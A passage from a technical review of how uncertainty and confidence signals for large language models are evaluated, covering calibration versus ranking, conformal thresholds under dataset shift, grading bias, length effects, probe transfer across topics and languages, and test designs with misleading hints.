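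Calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version further trained on human preferences. In the further-trained version, the calibration error of a sampling signal fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498, which is chance level. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 200 questions, but an evaluator who looked only at calibration would have picked the version whose signal couldn't rank answers.

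### Do confidences have to be coherent?

The same study proposes a stricter standard than calibration. It tests whether a model's confidences could all belong to one consistent forecaster. Three of its tests come straight from the rules of probability:

- Confidences in rival answers to the same question should add up to 1.
- Confidence in the answer to a two-step question should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step, given the first.
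- Confidence should not fall when the experimenter supplies the answer to the first step.

For example, "What is the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born?" becomes "What is the capital of Poland?" once the model has the first answer.

The main experiment used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. It compared a stated probability, a True/False check and SliCK, which is the share of 16 sampled answers that agree in meaning. The probabilities of rival answers should add up to 1, but the totals for stated probabilities were off by an average of 5.1, as would happen if a model gave six different answers and called each one nearly certain. The totals for the True/False check were off by 4.1. SliCK always passes this test because shares of one set of samples must add up to 1.

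SliCK did much worse on the third test. When the logically easier version of a two-step question replaced the full one, SliCK's confidence fell on 31% of the questions, compared with 4.9% for stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities passed mainly because nearly all of them were close to 1, and a signal that is always 1 can never fall. A useless signal can therefore pass this test as easily as it passes a calibration test.

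The 31% is also an imperfect measure of incoherence. SliCK records how often a model gives an answer, and the study has to assume that this frequency equals the model's degree of belief. But the frequency changes with the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. Two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 at 0.5, the temperature used in the experiment. At most one of these pairs can match the model's belief. The study acknowledges that violations could occur because this assumption fails, but argues that the scores can't be treated as coherent probabilities whether the cause is a failed assumption or incoherent beliefs.

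Sampling noise could also explain many of the violations. Suppose the model's most common answer has a true share of 0.8 in both versions of a question. With 16 samples of each, the full version will come out higher about 41% of the time by chance. Noise would matter less if the second version were much easier for the model. The study found that disagreement between paraphrases grew as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16. It presents this as evidence against sampling noise, but the check covered only paraphrases, not the two-step questions. In five other models, the violation rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 points.

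Even a consistent forecaster could fail the test. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where Curie was born. If it wrongly believes she was born in France, it may be certain that the answer is Paris. Told that the country is Poland, it may be slightly less sure of Warsaw than it was of Paris. Its confidence falls even though its beliefs don't conflict. The correct answer to the full question depends on the correct answer to the second step, but the model may reach a wrong answer without it.

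More importantly for choosing a signal, SliCK ranked answers far better than the others, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.596 for the True/False check and 0.559 for stated probabilities. Coherence matters when a program multiplies confidences along a chain of steps, but it is a poor guide to which signal will catch more wrong answers.

### A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another

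Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested whether a cut-off survives a change of dataset. They compared 19 signals, and separately tried typos, chat histories and prompts that urge confidence. Their measure starts with recall, the share of wrong answers that a threshold flags. For each target recall r\* from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001, they found the threshold that reached the target on 500 calibration questions. They then applied it to 1,000 test questions and recorded the recall r that it achieved there. The average recall error is the mean gap over the set R of targets:

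average recall error = (1 ÷ |R|) × Σ |r\* − r|

If a threshold is meant to catch 80% of errors, the gap is 0.20 whether it catches 60% or 100% of them.

For the table below, Llama 3 (8B) answered test questions from TriviaQA. The experimenters set the thresholds on other TriviaQA questions, on Natural Questions (another trivia-like collection) or on GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Signal | Set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on GSM8K |
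|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

Most thresholds worked well on new questions from the same dataset, and most did worse on mathematics questions. Results on the similar dataset were mixed, and the probe's threshold did slightly better there. Stated confidence did badly on every dataset, probably because when a model uses only a few round numbers, there are few places to set a threshold.

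Only four signals kept the error below 0.10 in every setting, including tests on GSM8K and on GPT-4o-mini. They were semantic entropy, two scores based on how far sampled answers spread, and MARS, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer. LARS, a small trained model that reads token probabilities, had the worst result. On GPT-4o-mini, its error on mathematics was 0.025 with a threshold set on mathematics and 0.395 with one set on TriviaQA.

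Average recall error isn't enough to choose between signals, because random scores would do very well on it. Random scores have the same distribution on every dataset, so a threshold that flags 80% of errors on one will flag about 80% on another. With 150 wrong answers in the calibration set and 300 in the test set, their average recall error would be about 0.03, as good as the best entries in the table. But the threshold would also flag about 80% of the correct answers, so a threshold test also has to measure how many correct answers are flagged.

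Conformal prediction tries to put a guarantee behind a threshold. For multiple-choice questions the usual method has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerated error rate, such as 10%, and collect calibration questions with known answers.
2. Score each question as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct option.
3. Sort the scores and choose a cut-off. With 99 questions and a 10% error rate, it is the 90th smallest score.
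4. On a new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The returned set therefore contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. The formal assumption is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and new questions would not change their joint probabilities. The 90% is an average, so results on one class of inputs can still be poor.

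A change of topic is enough to break the assumption. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated on one subject of the MMLU exam and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. All 16 models fell well below the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and several did on more than half. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones raised median coverage for every model. It also made the answer sets larger, and the method needs a batch of the new questions in advance, though not their answers.

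The assumption can also fail when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only settings such as the temperature or the numerical precision of the model's weights. They found that tests run with the same settings as calibration can substantially overstate how often the returned sets will contain the right answer in use.

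Whether a transferred threshold is too lax or too strict depends on the direction of the transfer. In *SCOPE* (2026), which applies conformal methods to models that judge pairs of answers, a threshold from an easier benchmark allowed error rates of up to 20% against a 10% target. The reverse transfer was too strict, with error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case of strictness: two models answered nothing when thresholds were moved from MMLU to the science test ARC.

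A few new labelled examples won't always fix this. In the same study, 25 examples were too few to certify an error rate below 10% at 95% confidence. A system that is wrong 10% of the time will get 25 answers right in a row with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, so even 25 correct answers are not enough. Certifying that rate takes at least 29 examples without an error.

A wide safety margin can help a transferred threshold stay within its error limit. In *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, 19 of 20 transferred thresholds kept the omission rate within the 15% limit, and the other reached 15.5%, even though the formal guarantee no longer applied. Their omission rates had started well below the limit.

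The strongest case is for choosing between signals by how well they rank right answers above wrong ones within each input class. New labelled examples can be used to correct a signal's calibration or reset its threshold, but neither change will help a signal that ranks answers at random to separate right from wrong. A fixed threshold should still be tested on unusual inputs if it will be used on them, because even when a signal ranks perfectly within every class, the threshold can reject all the answers in one of them. The choice between AUROC and PRR as the measure of ranking may matter less. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found the two almost perfectly correlated in their tests of more than 50 models.

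### The marking method can pick the winner

AUROC, calibration and recall all take the correctness labels as given. As *Position* (2026) points out, nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be, so evaluators use correctness as a stand-in. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 labelled correctness automatically, and only 14 of those 61 checked the labels against human judgement.

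Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that the damage from wrong labels depends on whether the marking errors are related to the signal. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. An AUROC compares one answer of each kind, so there are four possibilities:

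- Both labels are right, with probability ab, and the comparison gives the true AUROC, A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the comparison gives 1 − A.
- Only one label is wrong, which can happen in two ways. Both answers are then really of the same kind, and the comparison gives 0.5.

These values hold only if the marking errors are independent of the signal once the true label is fixed. Adding the cases together and simplifying gives

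measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

The factor a + b − 1 is the same for every signal, so random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but preserve the expected order, provided a + b is greater than 1. For example, if a and b are both 0.9, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. In a finite sample, random errors also add noise, which can swap the order of signals with similar AUROCs.

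The loss is larger when a model rarely errs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and a marker randomly mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The marker labels 180 answers wrong, but only 90 of those are wrong. The factor drops to 0.49, so a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.65, and the gap between 0.80 and 0.70 shrinks by about half. Answers therefore need especially careful marking in input classes with few errors.

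Marking errors that are related to a signal can change the order in which signals rank. Suppose a test has 50 short and 50 long answers, and 60% of each group are right. Answer length then tells us nothing about correctness, and its AUROC is 0.5. If the marker wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, most of the answers marked wrong are long, and the measured AUROC for length rises to 0.65. Adding more questions would leave this bias in place while narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong value.

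Santilli and colleagues then tested for this effect in practice with seven marking methods, eight signals, four datasets and four models. Changing only the marking method changed the ranking of the signals. To find out which methods to trust, they had four people mark each of 450 answers from one Qwen model. Methods based on language models agreed best with the people. Many methods that compare words or overall similarity agreed poorly, and their results depended heavily on the cut-off for a correct answer. The human check covered only short factual answers, so it doesn't show that a language model would mark long texts or answers to nonsense questions equally well. If one model both marks the answers and supplies the signal, its mistakes may favour that signal.

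Ilia and Aziz used human labels to rank seven signals on four small models, using 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. The signal that ranked first under human marking often came fourth to sixth under the worst automatic markers. For Llama 3.1 (8B) on TriviaQA, stated confidence ranked first under human marking, but its average rank was 2.3 under good automatic markers and 4.4 under bad ones. Random label errors also lower the best signals' scores the most, because those scores are furthest from 0.5, but random errors alone should not change the order. With 100 questions in each comparison, some of the human rankings may be partly due to chance.

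This lets researchers choose a flattering marking method, even without meaning to. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much that choice can raise a signal's rank. They kept each signal's scores fixed and looked for the marking method that ranked it highest. The reference was an average over several language-model judges.

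| Signal | In the top three, reference marking | In the top three, most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Their remedy is to calculate the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, then average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further improvement. Averaging reduces errors specific to individual judges, but not a bias they all share.

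Tasks with exact answers avoid the problem of deciding which answers count as correct. Amit and colleagues generated tasks such as matrix multiplication, where a program can compute every correct entry in advance. Using these entries as labels, they found that step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate but made their confidence less useful for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. This approach suits mathematics and code better than questions with many acceptable wordings.

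### Answer length affects both the signal and the marker

Answer length can affect both a signal and a marker. Sequence probability makes long answers look uncertain, and many word-overlap markers penalise them too. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the answer contains the whole reference, but only one of the answer's six words matches. F1, the usual way to combine those two shares, gives 0.29. That is below the common cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5, so the answer would be marked wrong at either one.

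Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone competed well with real uncertainty signals when answers were marked by word overlap or similarity, but came last when language models judged them. In the study by Ielanskyi and colleagues, length still ranked in the top three in 31% of cases under their reference marking. Its strong performance is therefore not always an artefact of marking. On some datasets, longer answers may be wrong more often.

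Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't remove the effect of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that in translation, uncertainty from sequence probability rose with length, while perplexity and average token entropy fell. They fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the length, then subtract the prediction from the score. Suppose the line is 1 + 0.1 × the number of tokens. A 20-token answer with a score of 3.0 has a predicted score of 3.0, so its corrected score is 0. A 5-token answer with a score of 2.5 has a predicted score of 1.5, so its corrected score is 1.0. After the correction, the short answer ranks as more uncertain than the long one, although its original score was lower.

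In translation, the correction raised the PRR of sequence probability by an average of 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the quality measure. It added 0.03 in summarisation and nothing in school mathematics, although it raised the PRR of perplexity by 0.09 in mathematics.

Subtracting length can discard real information. In mathematics, longer solutions were less often right, presumably because harder problems need more steps. For such tasks the researchers fit a second line, which predicts quality from length, and use it to add the real trend back to the score. This requires labelled answers, so the corrected score is no longer an untrained signal, and a fair comparison would also train the competing signals on the same labels. If the labels come from a grader that penalises long answers, the second line will also add that bias back to the score.

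Both fitted lines may fail on new kinds of input. A line fitted to five-word trivia answers, for example, is of little use for the paragraph a model may write to correct a false premise. Evaluators need to grade long answers fairly before they can judge any correction for length, and they should report answer length as a separate baseline.

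## Do signals survive a change of topic or style?

An uncertainty signal can look worse when the questions move from trivia to medicine, or from English to Spanish, for reasons that have little to do with the signal. The medical questions may be harder, and a careless translation may change a question's meaning. A test of topic or style should therefore change one thing at a time, but most published tests change several.

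### A change of background or a change of meaning

The distinction comes from work on text classifiers. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides the features of a text into semantic ones, which help to predict its label, and background ones, which don't. In film reviews labelled positive or negative, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. Formally, a background feature φ_b has the same distribution whatever the label y is:

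p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b)

Going from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift. A semantic shift adds classes that were not in the training data, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. The distinction between background and semantic shifts is close to the earlier one between covariate and semantic shifts, which later work such as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses.

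The 2021 experiments compared a classifier's confidence in its top label with perplexity from a language model trained on the familiar texts, using each to detect unusual text in 14 pairs of datasets. Confidence did better on both pairs that introduced new classes, while perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs that changed the background. For example, perplexity separated film reviews from Yelp's business reviews with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.58 for confidence. The classifier was about equally accurate on both sets of reviews.

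For an uncertainty signal, the label is whether the model's answer is right. By the formula, topic is a background feature only if the model is equally accurate on every topic. If the model is less accurate on medicine than on general knowledge, topic itself predicts error. Evaluating both topics together then inflates the score of a signal that only detects medical questions, as in the earlier calculation with nonsense questions.

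*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) found this problem in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. Llama 2 (7B) made unsupported claims in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, but in only about half of its summaries and answers to questions. A rule that flagged every text written from structured data, and nothing else, had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the best detector in the comparison.

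### Building the two classes

To test a change of topic, the designer picks a subject missing from the probe's training data and from the examples used to set the threshold. The question format, prompt, expected answer length and marking method stay the same. The designer then compares the model's accuracy on the old and new topics. If it differs, the designer can select questions so that several other models are about equally accurate on both sets, since this doesn't use the answers on which the signals will be scored.

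Errors may be harder to detect on one topic than another even when the model is equally accurate on both, so the evaluator should train one probe on the original topic and another on the new topic, then test both on the new topic. Suppose a probe trained on general knowledge has an AUROC of 0.85 on general knowledge and 0.72 on medicine. If a probe trained on medical questions reaches only 0.74 on the same medical test, the change of topic accounts for 0.02 of the 0.13 drop. The other 0.11 reflects how much harder it is to rank answers to these medical questions.

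In the style class, each ordinary question has a partner that asks for the same fact in informal language, a dialect or another language. The next section covers typing errors. To check that the meaning hasn't changed, someone who hasn't seen the original can translate the rewrite back, and a second person or a model can test whether each version entails the other. The reference answer needs a separate check because a literal translation can change which answer is right. For example, "billion" might be translated as the Spanish *billón*, which means a million million.

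Difficulty is harder to hold constant, because a model may be less able to answer a question when it is written in dialect. A good uncertainty score should then rise. The evaluator can group the pairs of questions by how the model's answer changed between the two versions. The score should hardly change if the answer stayed the same, but it should rise if a right answer became wrong. Averaging over all pairs would hide this difference.

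The form of the answer should also stay the same across languages, because a translation with more tokens has a lower sequence probability even if the model is no less confident of the fact. Questions with numerical answers avoid most of this problem. All versions of a question should be in the same split, either training or test. Otherwise, a probe could be trained on a question in English and tested on the same question in French.

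### What happens as the training data move away

ProbeDrift, the test suite by Stacey and colleagues, keeps the test questions fixed and varies the training data across the five settings described earlier. They trained over 2,000 probes, usually on 1,800 examples each. The short-answer tests were TriviaQA, SciQ (school science) and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage). The long-answer tests were PubMedQA (biomedical research) and two collections of news articles to summarise. For the main results they used AlignScore, a model that estimates whether an answer is consistent with the reference.

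The table gives average PRRs for Llama 3.1 (8B). SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes activations as input, and Uhead is a small transformer that takes the model's attention weights as input. SATRMD is a density-based probe, and HUQ-SATMD combines a density-based probe with sequence probability.

| Signal | Same dataset | Mixture of other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
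|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answers** | | | | | |
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, top layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **Long answers** | | | | | |
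| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| SATRMD | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sequence probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat sequence probability when its training data came from the test dataset, but lost in the other four settings. Of the 11 trained or hybrid signals, only HUQ-SATMD beat sequence probability outside its training data, and only by 0.02 in one setting. None did for Gemma 2 (9B). On that model, sequence probability scored 0.64, and the middle-layer probe fell from 0.58 to between 0.11 and 0.35. On long answers, every signal was close to chance outside its training data.

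Performance doesn't fall steadily from left to right. The middle-layer probe did worse after training on one dataset for the same task (0.26) than after training on several datasets for a different task (0.35), so variety in the training data may matter as much as similarity. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes of subject, answer length, difficulty and variety. ProbeDrift therefore shows that probes do worse on data unlike their training data, but not how much of the loss comes from the change of topic.

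Some probe design choices have little effect on familiar data but a large effect when the probe is trained on a different task. In a smaller set of tests, averaged over both models, a probe that read the last token of the answer had a PRR of 0.57 on familiar data, and one that averaged over the answer's tokens had a PRR of 0.58. After training on a different task, the two scored 0.09 and 0.25. Moving the averaging probe from the middle layer to the last one lowered its PRR from 0.58 to 0.52 on familiar data, and from 0.25 to −0.05 after training on a different task.

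The activations still carry information about whether an answer is right. Linear probes did well when they were trained and tested on the same dataset. The pattern that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones seems to change between datasets, so the weights learned on one dataset don't fit another.

### Why the baseline's row is flat

Sequence probability uses no training examples, and the test questions and answers never change, so its PRR is the same in all five settings. That PRR is a fair baseline for the probes because it shows what a user could get without training anything. But its being constant isn't evidence that sequence probability still works when the topic changes. When the test data changed from short answers to long ones, its PRR fell from 0.57 to −0.01. In a suite where the test questions change, the baseline will change too, so the evaluator has to recompute it for each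 class.

How much performance the probes lose depends on how the answers are graded. When Stacey and colleagues used a language model to grade short answers, the middle-layer probe's PRR fell from 0.68 to 0.48 when it was trained on several datasets for another task, a drop to 71% of its original value. It kept 56% with AlignScore and 47% with exact matching. The 0.57 for sequence probability was calculated with AlignScore, so it isn't the right baseline for the 0.48.

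The choice of training scores matters even more for long answers. On a smaller set of tests, a probe trained and tested on AlignScore scores had a PRR of 0.39 on familiar data, while one trained on a language model's scores and tested on AlignScore scores had a PRR of −0.08. The two scoring methods evidently measure different things in long texts, so a probe can seem to fail on a new topic when the drop actually comes from a change in scoring method.

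Stacey and colleagues also combined the two approaches in a method called Hybrid Back-Off. It uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each answer's activations lie from the probe's training data, and relies more on sequence probability as that distance grows. The method therefore uses the density score only to detect unusual inputs, which such scores do well. On short answers from Llama, the hybrid scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 with the mixture of other datasets, and 0.57 in the remaining settings, where it did no better than sequence probability alone. For Gemma, it did slightly worse than sequence probability with the mixture (0.61 versus 0.64).

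The method falls back on a signal that may be useless. On long answers from Llama, it scored only 0.20 on familiar data, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone. It also converts both scores to ranks within the whole test set, so a system that handles one question at a time would need a stored set of answers to rank against.

### Studies that seem to disagree

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained linear probes on 19 kinds of feature and seven datasets, which they grouped into short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice questions. For Qwen3 (8B), performance dropped only slightly when the training and test data came from different datasets in the same group. A probe on activations averaged over tokens and layers had an AUROC of 0.80 in that setting, but 0.64 across groups. A probe on the lookback ratio, which compares attention to the prompt with attention to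 the answer so far, fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The most stable feature set, which combined token entropy with two measures of how much activations vary between layers, fell only from 0.76 to 0.75.

Token probabilities had an AUROC below 0.6 in these experiments, which seems to contradict ProbeDrift. The difference may arise because Srey and colleagues used the average of the highest token probabilities, not the product, and fed it to a trained probe. A linear probe given a single number can only keep or reverse that number's ranking. If a signal has an AUROC of 0.75 and the probe learns the wrong direction from four of ten training sets, the average AUROC is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. Srey and colleagues report such reversals for the two measures of variation between layers, and entropy's AUROC of 0.42 across groups is consistent with the same problem. An untrained signal can't fail this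 way because its direction is fixed.

Findings still conflict on how well probes transfer between datasets with the same question format. The middle-layer probe in ProbeDrift lost more than half its PRR after training on one other dataset for the same task, while the probes of Srey and colleagues lost little. Srey and colleagues included yes/no and multiple-choice questions in their same-format pairs, and the answers to these look almost identical across datasets, which may make transfer easier. Their transfer results also come from single runs with test splits of about 200 answers. They also found that larger probes usually transferred worse than linear ones, whereas Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be much less robust.

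Another experiment by Srey and colleagues comes closer to changing only the topic. They asked Qwen3 (8B) to write about people, artworks, books, cities and other subjects, and split the texts into single claims. A probe trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on the biography set and an average of 0.62 on eight other sets. Token entropy, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.67 on biographies and averaged 0.68 on the other sets, where it outperformed the probe on average.

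One of the eight other sets also consisted of biographies, and the probe scored only 0.65 on it. The subject had hardly changed, so topic can't account for most of the loss. The sets also differed in accuracy and grading. Only 33% of the original biography claims were correct, compared with 67–89% in the other sets, and the grader had reference documents only for the original biographies. To control for such differences, a test of topic change needs a second set of questions on the old topic, from the same source as the new questions.

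Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* that density scores and P(True) do better on unusual inputs, while signals based on token probabilities suit ordinary ones. This conflicts with ProbeDrift's findings. They tested 12 signals on Llama 2 (7B), using two ordinary datasets and one unusual one, ALCUNA, which asks about invented organisms. The table shows PRRs on ALCUNA under three ways of marking the same model's answers.

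| Signal | Marked by Gemma | Marked by Vicuna | Marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| P(True) | −0.03 | −0.75 | 0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sequence probability | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.71 |

The conclusion rests mainly on Gemma's marks. With human marks, which covered a sample of 600 answers, token entropy was the best of the 12 signals, and Mahalanobis distance and P(True) tied for tenth. P(True) did better on ALCUNA than on the two ordinary datasets, where its PRRs under human marks were negative, but most other signals still beat it. ALCUNA also tests unanswerable questions rather than a change of topic. The model can't know facts about a newly invented organism, and the researchers gave "I don't know" the highest mark. This makes the dataset more like the false-premise and nonsense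 classes than like medical trivia.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*. Their models choose where to click based on a screenshot and an instruction, and a click outside the target counts as an error. The researchers ranked 27 signals by AUROC for each combination of four open models and four datasets, then compared the rankings using Spearman's ρ, which has the same scale as Kendall's τ. The average over all 120 pairs of combinations was 0.71. Agreement was highest when only the dataset changed, reaching 0.97. Probes and density scores ranked highest in most combinations.

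These results are compatible with ProbeDrift because the researchers refitted every probe and density score on part of each new dataset. They tested whether the best choice of signal carries over, not whether a fitted probe does. The results are therefore somewhat reassuring only for teams that have labelled examples from the new topic. The task also stayed the same throughout. When Agnimo and colleagues changed the task, in the comparison described earlier, the rankings hardly agreed.

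The choice of signal didn't carry over from open models to closed ones. On the eight signals available from both, the average ρ between an open Qwen model and three commercial models was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.37. An evaluator who can only run small open models therefore can't assume that the signal that works best on them will also work best on a commercial model.

The studies disagree mostly because of differences in design, namely refitting in the computer-use study, marking in the study of invented organisms, and the trained use of token probabilities by Srey and colleagues. For short factual answers, when no new labels are available, ProbeDrift gives good reason to prefer sequence probability to a probe trained on other data. The stable feature set found by Srey and colleagues might be an exception, but their transfer tests between benchmarks didn't compare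 it with untrained sequence probability on the same answers.

### Rewording the prompt

There is less evidence about style. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether a signal stays put when only the wording of the instruction changes. They wrote ten versions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and left the question itself alone. For each question they kept the versions that led to an answer with the same meaning as the default version's, and computed

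robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of the confidence across those versions

The study covered ten signals, 11 models and four sets of factual questions. Confidences of 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84 have a standard deviation of 0.03, so a signal that always varied this much would have a robustness of 0.97. On SciQ, stated confidence scored 0.99 for robustness, P(True) 0.95, sequence probability 0.94 and SAPLMA 0.89.

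These robustness figures are a poor guide to which signal to use. A signal that gave every answer the same score would get a robustness of 1. On SciQ, stated confidence was among the steadiest signals but had an AUROC of only 0.64, while SAPLMA was the least steady and had the highest AUROC, 0.75. Robustness also depends on the scale of the scores. When the researchers recalibrated sequence probability with a fitted curve, its robustness rose from 0.94 to 0.99 because the curve squeezed the scores into a narrower range, but its AUROC stayed at 0.68. A fairer measure would divide the variation between wordings by the variation between questions, and evaluators should report it beside the AUROC.

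The rewordings were also mild. All were in English, and none changed the style of the question. Xia and colleagues note that stronger changes are hard to make without altering the meaning, which is why a style class needs the checks on meaning described above.

### Changing the language

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested a larger change. Their method learns a confidence score without any correctness labels:

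1. Generate two answers to each training question and record whether they agree (1) or not (0).
2. Train a logistic regression to predict agreement from the activations at the last token of the first answer.
3. On further questions, fit a rising curve that converts this prediction into the observed rate of agreement.

In use, the model has to write only one answer. The method can also skip the second step and fit the curve to the average token probability. Either way, the target is agreement rather than correctness, so the score, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model makes consistently.

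The language test used mathematics problems from PolyMath in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian. The researchers divided the languages into two groups in four ways, such as Romance languages against the rest. For each division, they trained on one group and tested on the other, then swapped the groups. They also trained on one dataset and tested on another. The table shows the expected calibration error against correctness, where lower is better.

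| Signal | New language | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| The same, with the fitted curve | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned agreement score | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Most of the improvement in a new language came from the curve, which corrects calibration but not ranking. The learned score can change the ranking, and its Brier score in a new language was 0.139, compared with 0.153 for token probability with the curve. The difference may reflect better ranking, but the Brier score combines ranking with calibration, and separating them requires an AUROC for each language.

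The curve also transferred better to new languages than to a new mathematics dataset. It cut the calibration error of token probability by 40% when it was fitted on one group of languages and applied to the other. But it raised the error from 0.101 for the unadjusted scores to 0.140 when it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and applied to the other.

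## Do signals survive misleading hints and long inputs?

Misleading hints and long preambles both add text to a question without changing its right answer, so each item can be compared with the same question without the added text. If the answer or the uncertainty score differs between the two, the cause is either the added text or chance variation between samples. Changing the topic doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because a new topic needs new questions.

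### Matched versions of a question

For hints, the suite needs four versions of each question.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| No hint | In which year did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? |
| True hint | My teacher says it was 1969. In which year did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? |
| False hint | My teacher says it was 1971. In which year did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? |
| Irrelevant hint | My teacher was born in 1971. In which year did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? |

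The irrelevant hint measures the effect of the extra words and a stray date alone. True hints are needed because in a test with only false hints, every answer that repeats the hint is wrong. A program that checked whether the answer matched the hint would then look like an excellent uncertainty signal. With equal numbers of true and false hints, the same program would have an AUROC of 0.5 on a model that always followed them. The evaluator can pool the true-hint and false-hint versions when computing an AUROC, because their wording doesn't reveal which hints are true.

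A false hint also changes the errors a signal has to detect. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 plain questions right and an uncertainty signal detects its errors with an AUROC of 0.85. False hints then turn 40 of the right answers into wrong ones. Because the model is confident about what it has just read, the new errors get a higher uncertainty score than the remaining right answers in only 30% of comparisons. If the signal still ranks the old errors as well as before, the AUROC for all 60 errors is (20 × 0.85 + 40 × 0.30) ÷ 60, or about 0.48. That is close to chance, even though the signal failed only on the answers that the hints changed, so evaluators should report those answers separately.

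Padding needs more care, because lengthening an input often changes other things too. The model may write a longer answer, which lowers its sequence probability and can bias the correctness labels, as described earlier. The evidence may also become harder to find. In a forty-page history of space flight, the date of the Apollo 11 landing appears among hundreds of other dates, and the model may get it wrong because of those dates rather than the length.

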